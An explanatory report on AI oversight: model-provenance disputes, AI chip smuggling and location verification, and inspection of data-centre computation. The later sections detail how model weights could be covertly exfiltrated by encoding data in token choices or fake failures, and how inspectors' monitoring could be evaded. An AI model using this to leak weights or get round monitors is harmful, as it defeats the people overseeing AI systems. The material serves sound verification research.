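A rival can copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights by training another model on the original's answers. This is called distillation. Bin Adil and Aamir say that no comparison of weights can detect it, because the new model's weights don't come from the original's.

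SELF's results for three DeepSeek models are easy to misread. DeepSeek made these models by training Qwen and Llama models on answers from its R1 model. SELF found distances of less than 5 between these models and the Qwen and Llama models, which correctly identified the starting weights but gave no information about R1.

A watermark in the teacher's text can supply the missing evidence, because a student can learn the teacher's preference for green tokens or a similar signal. This happened in the MarkTune test described earlier, where the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities. A student trained only on finished answers gets less information, so its preference would probably be weaker.

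A weak preference may be enough, because a tester can ask the student for as much text as they need. Suppose half of all tokens would be green by chance, but 53% of the student's tokens are green. In a 200-token answer, that means six extra green tokens and a z-score of 0.85. In 10,000 tokens, it means 300 extra and a z-score of 6. If the tokens were independent, a score that high would almost never occur by chance.

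Dao and colleagues found that some watermark keys favour common phrases, so the tester should run the same check on models that never learned from the teacher. A positive result also doesn't prove deliberate copying, because watermarked text from the large AI companies now circulates on the web and a developer could collect it by accident.

### Accusations against Huawei and Upstage

On 4 July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group had measured how widely the attention weights varied in each layer, and the layer-by-layer results for the two models had a correlation of 0.927. Bin Adil and Aamir report that unrelated pairs in the same analysis scored roughly 0.3 to 0.7 and derived pairs above 0.9. According to Zhang (2025), HonestAGI also found the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group"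 in Huawei's code.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day, saying it had not taken another company's model and trained it further (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab said it had made key innovations in the design and built the model entirely on Huawei's own chips. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab acknowledged using other developers' open-source code and said it had followed the relevant rules.

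Huawei's answer explains the copyright notice, because a company can use Qwen's published code without using its weights, but it doesn't explain the correlation. That correlation is between two short curves, with one point for each layer, and is much weaker evidence than a match between millions of individual weights. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that no neutral party could repeat it. The public evidence justifies suspicion that Huawei used Qwen's weights but doesn't settle whether it did.

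In January 2026, a Korean dispute over the origin of Upstage's Solar Open 100B model ended within three days. Upstage had entered the model in a government project that required teams to train their models from scratch. Ko Seok-hyun, head of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Solar Open 100B came from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, the evidence was a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the numbers passing through a model.

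Upstage held a public session the next day and disclosed training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, said that LayerNorm weights are similar in most language models. He also said that the two models shared only 41% of Solar's token vocabulary, whereas related models usually share more than 70%. According to Digital Today, Kim also argued that the disputed weights make up only 0.0004% of the model, so the other 99.9996% is completely different. This argument is weak because the small size of the part that Ko compared provides no evidence about the rest.

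Kim was right about the similarity measure, though. Suppose two unrelated models have LayerNorm weights scattered around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their expected cosine similarity is about

0.5² / (0.5² + 0.1²) = 0.96,

although the two lists have nothing in common except their average and spread. Ko apologised on 3 January. In Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, the company accepted that the similarity could be judged only against a baseline from other pairs of models.

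The training records helped resolve what comparing the weights could not. Checkpoints are especially useful because they let others follow the weights from their random starting values to the finished model, and a convincing fake series of checkpoints would be hard to make afterwards.

### Recognising stolen weights

Suppose someone steals the weights of an unreleased model without being detected and posts them under a new name. The developer's signature proves that an official copy is intact, but it doesn't help the public recognise the stolen one, because the thief has no reason to include it and changing a single weight changes the file's hash. Only a trait of the weights themselves can link the stolen copy to the original.

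One such leak occurred in 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. Nasery and colleagues report that it was confirmed to be a private model that its owner had shared for early access.

Zhang, Xu and Zheng imagine an investigation in which answer-based tests raise the first suspicion and a trusted examiner then gets temporary access to both sets of weights. If the thief offers the model only as an online service, the examiner would need the host's cooperation or a court order. The owner can prepare by storing a reference fingerprint, which takes less than 0.3 megabytes with the trajectory method.

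A match doesn't show who copied whom. SELF's distance from model A to model B is the same as from B to A, so a thief could claim to be the original developer. The owner needs evidence dated before the theft, such as training records or a time-stamped hash of the weights. A signature on the official copy can also establish that the owner had the weights first.

A fingerprint would match whether the weights were licensed or stolen, so the examiner also needs to know whether the other party had permission. In March 2026, users noticed references to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 in Composer 2, Cursor's coding model. Cursor then confirmed that it had built on Kimi, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports, and said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the final one. In a response reproduced by Willison (2026),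 Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described Cursor's access to Kimi as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

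## Tracking AI chips and what they compute

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer with conspiring to divert AI servers to China in violation of export controls. Part of the case concerns serial-number stickers, the simplest attached record a chip or server can have.

In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that three men directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. A shipping firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants allegedly filled storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas of the servers to deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff.

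The US Department of Commerce later arranged its own inspection. Before it took place, one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates the staging to December 2025.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November to March 2027. The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was a fugitive when prosecutors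 announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant.

If the allegations are true, an inspector who only compared serial numbers with a list could have found everything in order, because the records were genuine but attached to the wrong objects. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that inspectors also test whether the equipment works and look for signs that someone has moved the stickers. For a stronger check, it recommends switching on a chip and having it prove its identity cryptographically.

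### From the sticker to the silicon

A dummy can carry a sticker but can't run software. Advanced AI chips contain a secret key that allows them to make attestations, the signed statements described earlier for phones and servers. To check a chip's identity, an inspector sends it a random number *r*. The chip returns

*s* = Sign(secret key, *r*),

and the inspector checks *s* against the public key that the manufacturer recorded for that chip. Because *r* is new each time, nobody can pass the check by replaying an old answer.

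The key is harder to remove than a sticker, but it is still information that the manufacturer put there, and someone who extracts it can use it elsewhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia didn't design this security system to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. Such an attacker might be able to read the key with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope. A smuggler who controls thousands of chips has plenty of time to try and good reason to buy the equipment.

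Tee and Happel therefore propose identifying a chip by its physical variation. Two graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models) of the same type differ slightly because manufacturing is never perfectly uniform. Tee and Happel's program detects these differences by having a GPU's many parallel processors race to read a shared counter and increase it by one. The number each processor reads shows its place in the race. The order varies from chip to chip, and the long list of numbers from many rounds serves as the chip's fingerprint.

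A single fixed fingerprint would be useless, because the operator could record it once and replay it after selling the chip. The program therefore takes a random number, called a seed, which determines the delays and which part of each processor takes part. A different seed gives a different fingerprint. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would run the program with many seeds and store the results. An inspector would later choose an unused seed and compare the new result *a* with the stored one *b* by adding up the differences,

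distance = Σ|*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|.

The researchers rented 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs and ran the program on each GPU ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as the stored fingerprints and tried to identify the chip from the other two. A single run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). When they took the better match from two runs, they identified every chip (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

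These results show that the differences exist and that ordinary software can measure them, but they don't establish the false positive rate that an inspector would need. The test involved finding the closest match among 24 chips, and some chip is always the closest. In practice, an inspector would need to determine whether the chip in front of them is the one on the list, and how often a different chip would come close enough to pass. The researchers also haven't tested whether a chip's fingerprint stays the same after transport, a restart or a change in operating temperature.

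Registration could also be slow. An inspector who wanted to check a chip once a day for five years would need about 1,800 unused seeds. With eight stored runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, the manufacturer would have to run the program on each chip for almost 12 hours before selling it.

| Identifier | What the inspector compares | How someone could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Serial-number sticker | The number with a list | Move the sticker to another object |
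| Attestation key | The chip's signature with a stored public key | Extract the key from the chip |
| Physical fingerprint | The result of a new test with a stored one | Simulate the chip, if anyone learns how |

### Locating a chip by its reply time

Identifying a chip doesn't establish where it is. Satellite positioning is poorly suited to locating chips, because its signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. In its 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips*, IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank) judged that the most promising method was to measure how long a chip takes to reply to a message. The results are less precise than those from satellite positioning but much harder to fake.

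A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so

distance to the chip ≤ 200 km × (round trip in ms) / 2.

If a signal makes the round trip through fibre in 10 ms, the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because the round trip would take at least 26 ms. Radio links through the air are faster than fibre, so a cautious inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which extends the limit to 1,500 km and still excludes Shenzhen. Measurements from several landmarks can narrow the area further.

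An operator can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so a chip can seem farther away than it is but never closer. A quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean that the network was busy.

Busy networks create the main technical difficulty. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, explain that an inspector has to set the time limit *T* high enough to accept slow replies from honest chips. Suppose a smuggler moves a chip abroad and secretly connects it by fibre to the approved site. If *T*_min is the fastest honest reply, the length of fibre that the smuggler can hide is

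*d* = 200 km × (*T* − *T*_min) / 2,

or about 100 km for every millisecond of slack. If honest replies from a site in Singapore took between 3 and 33 ms and the inspector accepted all of them, the slack would hide 3,000 km of fibre, enough to reach Shenzhen. An inspector could avoid much of this problem by sending many signals and judging the chip by its fastest reply, since an honest chip should sometimes answer quickly and a relayed one never can.

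Rajaraman and colleagues propose reducing the slack by building a 5G radio into the same package as the GPU, so that the reply never passes through the operator's computer. In their simulations, the spread in honest reply times fell to 2.60 ms, enough to hide about 260 km of fibre, and the inspector rejected every reply relayed over 300 km. The chip would also stop computing if it had not recently passed the check. But the method requires new chips and a private 5G cell at each site, and the researchers simulated only one chip in a cell with no other traffic.

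All these measurements assume that the reply comes from the right chip. If a smuggler has extracted the key, an ordinary computer in Singapore can answer every signal while the chip works in China. Physical fingerprints could show which chip replied, but at present they would make the timing too imprecise. One run of the fingerprinting program takes 2.9 seconds, so a variation of even 1%, or 29 ms, could hide 2,900 km of fibre. Tee and Happel also warn that an operator might speed up the program, for instance by running the chip above its rated speed, and use the time saved to move the chip further away.

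The method also works only when a chip is switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald note that it would not detect diversion during shipping or storage, which is when the servers in the Super Micro case allegedly disappeared. A smuggled chip that never responds would still be missing from its expected place, but somebody would have to notice its absence and follow up.

### What the US could introduce within a year

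Avellar and Grunewald assessed ten checks that they think the US could introduce in about a year. Six of them concern a chip's location.

| Check | Their rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing shipping and sales documents | Low | People can forge documents |
| Visiting the site | High | Expensive, and staff can stage a visit |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | AI-generated video could replace the feed |
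| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | The same, though harder to do live |
| Random requests to return a chip | High | Needs a registry of owners |
| Reply time | High | Relays, extracted keys and compromised landmarks |

The other four cover who the customer is and whether the declared use fits its business. Avellar and Grunewald rate three of these medium and one low.

The ratings compare the checks with one another and don't measure how often each would catch a smuggler. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, also favors reply times backed by physical inspections, though it says the method has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. It expects the method mainly to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs. A single slow or missing reply is better described as a lead.

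For the video checks, as in earlier sections, an auditor has to know that the picture is genuine. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using cameras with a signing certificate stored in the hardware and making unpredictable requests, such as asking for a code to be held up. A signing flaw like the one in Nikon's camera would matter here too, but an auditor who chooses what the camera films has an advantage over someone who finds a picture online.

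Random returns apply an idea that has no equivalent for pictures. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, would pick serial numbers from a registry and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a US embassy or similar office. If 5% of a large company's chips were missing, 60 requests would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

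1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The burden on honest owners would be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 GPUs. A smuggler might still bring back a few chips before the deadline, because a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes only a few hours. The office would also have to switch on each chip and check its key, because otherwise the owner could send a replica with the right sticker.

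Almost every check in the table depends on an attached record. A key or a fingerprint can identify the chip that is responding, but only a registry can show where it is supposed to be and who is responsible for it. Existing export filings show cumulative shipments, not what is at a site today. CSET recommends making a single organisation responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after it changes hands several times.

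### Nvidia's software and the industry's objections

Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing a location check based on communication delays between the chips and its own servers. The check will reportedly appear first on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

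Operators choose whether to install the tool, so, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, they can also disable or remove it. It should help an honest company find out whether a reseller or an employee has moved its chips. But it would provide little evidence about a company involved in smuggling, unless customers had to keep the software running and someone investigated when it stopped reporting.

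Chip makers have objected to compulsory checks. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and other trade groups called the proposed tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full feasibility review first, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports. In March 2026, the SIA described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

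The objection about feasibility has weakened. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia didn't comment, and Foster said that it never put this in writing. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that software for checking location is "technically feasible to develop", and there is a working prototype on Nvidia's H100 chips. The group also argues that demanding proof at global scale before any deployment is a catch-22. The prototype still doesn't show how secure the method would be against smugglers with relays or stolen keys.

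Cost is also a weak objection. IAPS estimated that changing the chips' built-in software would cost less than $1 million, and that the landmarks would require 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. These figures are small for an industry whose customers allegedly bought $2.5 billion of servers through a single front company. They don't include the cost of investigating the leads.

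The commercial objection is harder to dismiss, because Nvidia fears that foreign customers will distrust chips that report to American servers, and Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of its products. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switches and that adding one would be a mistake. A reply-time check doesn't need a kill switch, since it only measures a delay. The 5G design, which stops a chip that fails its checks, is much closer to what those customers fear.

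Another objection is that location is the wrong thing to measure. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A perfect location check would produce the same result in both cases.

### The Chip Security Act

Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026.

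The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips, but it doesn't require reply-time checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, says the department could choose among about four options, including "periodic" inspections. Rehman objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because a company that knows the date can prepare. The Super Micro indictment supports this point, since the defendants allegedly prepared the dummies before the inspectors came.

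Newsroom America lists companies' own written assurances among the options. If the Commerce Department accepted those alone, the bill would add another attached record that a dishonest company could falsify. The bill's value as a source of evidence therefore depends mostly on decisions the department has not yet made.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills. The next day,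 Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the text could appear within days.

The Chip Security Act is probably one of the three, because it was among three chip bills being considered for the defence bill in November. As of 5 December, it was not law. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure in the final text is very likely to be enacted. Foster plans to go further in the new year with a bill that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. A system would verify the licence before a chip could connect.

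### Checking what the chips computed

A data centre's operator can log every job to show how it uses its chips. The log is an attached record, and even if it is append-only, the operator may have omitted or falsely described a job.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate these two problems. An inspector has to verify that the declared jobs were what the operator says they were, and that there were no undeclared ones, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. They have in mind a future agreement between rival countries, covering projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They propose six layers of evidence:

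1. Security features in the chips, which could record traces of what each chip did.
2. Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips.
3. Sensors that measure physical effects such as power use.
4. Programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. The work of national intelligence agencies.

Each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance largely on its own, so that the others still work if one fails. The last three layers need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

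Power measurements help because computation uses electricity whether or not anyone logs it. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its power use suggests 6.5 million busy chip-hours and the log accounts for only 5 million, then

undeclared use = 6.5 million − 5 million = 1.5 million chip-hours,

the equivalent of about 2,080 chips working all month. The estimate has to be accurate to be useful. If the 6.5 million could be wrong by 5%, an operator could hide the work of about 450 chips within the error. Baker and colleagues list predicting how much power a given job should draw as an unsolved problem.

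An operator could also exaggerate its declared jobs so that they appear to account for all the computing its chips did. Re-running samples is meant to prevent this. For a training run, the operator could supply two checkpoints and the data used between them. A separate computer that both sides trust would repeat only that stretch of training and compare the result with the later checkpoint. This would confirm that the declared job happened and how much computing it needed, so the inspector could subtract the right amount from the total. Researchers still need ways to detect data and code designed to pass such a test.

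### Hashing everything that enters and leaves

Re-running a sample proves little if the operator can invent the sample afterwards. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would prevent this by recording a hash of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre at the time it passes. Their design places a device on every cable to the outside world, and works as follows:

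1. The device rewrites the parts of each data packet that could hide a message, such as the arbitrary numbers that identify a connection. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can signal through their timing.
2. It computes hashes of the packets' contents and sends only the hashes to the inspector.
3. The operator keeps the original data.
4. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random. The operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the computation and checks that the declared model would have produced that output from that input.

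The hashes protect both sides. They reveal nothing useful about the operator's models or customers, but an operator who alters the data afterwards can't make it match. If a random sample contains *k* records and a share *p* of all records are false, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

An inspector who samples 3,200 records has a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1% of its records, however many records there are. But a sample of that size would have only about a 1 in 300,000 chance of including a single false record among a billion.

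Rival countries probably wouldn't trust each other's hardware, so the design avoids any processor that both must trust. A passive glass splitter on the cable sends each side a copy of the light, which lets the operator confirm that only hashes reach the inspector. To generate the random numbers for rewriting packets, each side commits to a secret number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two so that neither side can control the result. The design thus removes an important weakness of chip-based attestation, which requires everyone to trust the chip's manufacturer.

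The device covers only the cables. Guards or other physical monitoring would have to stop people from carrying data out on a drive or installing a hidden transmitter. The device also wouldn't directly prevent a secret computation inside the data centre, but it would make the results harder to get out.

### Detecting weights as they leave

An outside thief could send a model's weights out of a data centre, or the operator could secretly export a model it shouldn't have trained. Anyone sending a terabyte of weights through a monitored cable has to declare it as something else, such as answers to customers. If an inspector samples one of those supposed answers and re-runs the prompt, the model's output won't match it, which will expose the transfer.

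A more careful thief would hide the weights inside plausible answers. If the thief controls the model's random choices between tokens, those choices can encode data. A token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 can carry up to 17 bits. Cankaya and colleagues consider a very large data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. If every token were free to carry data, the data centre could in theory send 1 terabyte in about 20 minutes, but the answers would be gibberish.

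Re-running the answers with the same random numbers removes nearly all this freedom. Some remains because chips round numbers slightly differently when they group calculations differently, so the inspector has to tolerate small mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues use an estimate of 0.1 bits per token, based on earlier tests of one Qwen model. The hidden capacity is then

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

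enough to send 1 terabyte in about 2.3 days.

That is the worst case, in which the data centre runs at full capacity and the thief controls every answer. A thief who controlled 1% of the answers would need about 230 days. But the worst-case time is too short if the operator itself is the suspect. The best remedy is to make the computation exactly repeatable, so that the inspector can reject any mismatch. Cankaya and colleagues cite software released by the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that this is practical for a leading model.

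Other hidden channels are much slower. An operator could fake a hardware failure partway through an answer and use the point of interruption as a signal. At 96 failures a day, which would be normal for a data centre of this size, this method would carry about 1,000 bits a day. That could be enough to leak an encryption key, but sending 1 terabyte would take millions of years.

The inspector samples the data after it has passed, so this check could reveal that weights had left but might not stop them. Unlike the model fingerprints in the previous section, it doesn't require anyone to find the stolen copy. It could also show roughly when the weights left and from which data centre.

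### What exists and what is only proposed

Most methods for identifying and locating AI chips are close to practical use, but most methods for determining what the chips compute are still only proposals.

| Check | State of development |
|---|---|
| Attestation keys | Built into current advanced AI chips |
| Location by reply time | Rough prototype on Nvidia's H100, with Nvidia's own version in development |
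| Physical fingerprints | Tested on 24 GPUs |
| 5G radio in the chip package | Simulated |
| Hashing all data in and out | Designed, with a slow software simulation |
| Power use compared with declared jobs | Proposed, with the prediction of power use unsolved |
| Re-running samples | Tested for some model outputs, but not as part of a complete inspection system |

Cankaya and colleagues' simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a single cable at a data centre may carry 100 billion. They argue that hardware can close the gap, since other researchers have built devices that clean up traffic at the higher speed. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Nobody has yet tested the complete design against people trying to defeat it. Baker and colleagues warn that people will probably still be able to get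 around the layers based on chips, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

### How chips differ from pictures

A missing AI chip is much more informative than a missing label on a picture. A missing label usually means very little, partly because there is no list of all the pictures that should have one. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, so a registry could cover nearly all of them from the day of manufacture. A chip also can't be in two places or be copied the way a picture can, so a registered owner who can't produce it needs to explain why.

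Inspectors can also examine a chip directly by visiting the building, opening the server, switching on the chip or asking for it to be sent in. A fact-checker, by contrast, often has only a downloaded picture to examine. Large AI projects need thousands of chips in a building with a heavy power supply. Such a building is hard to hide, and Baker and colleagues suggest satellite images as supplementary evidence. Physical access also helps smugglers, because someone who has the chip can attack its key with laboratory equipment.

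The advantage applies only to the hardware. The chips produce model weights, which are stored in a file, and a registry of chips can't show where that file went once someone has copied it to an unmonitored computer.
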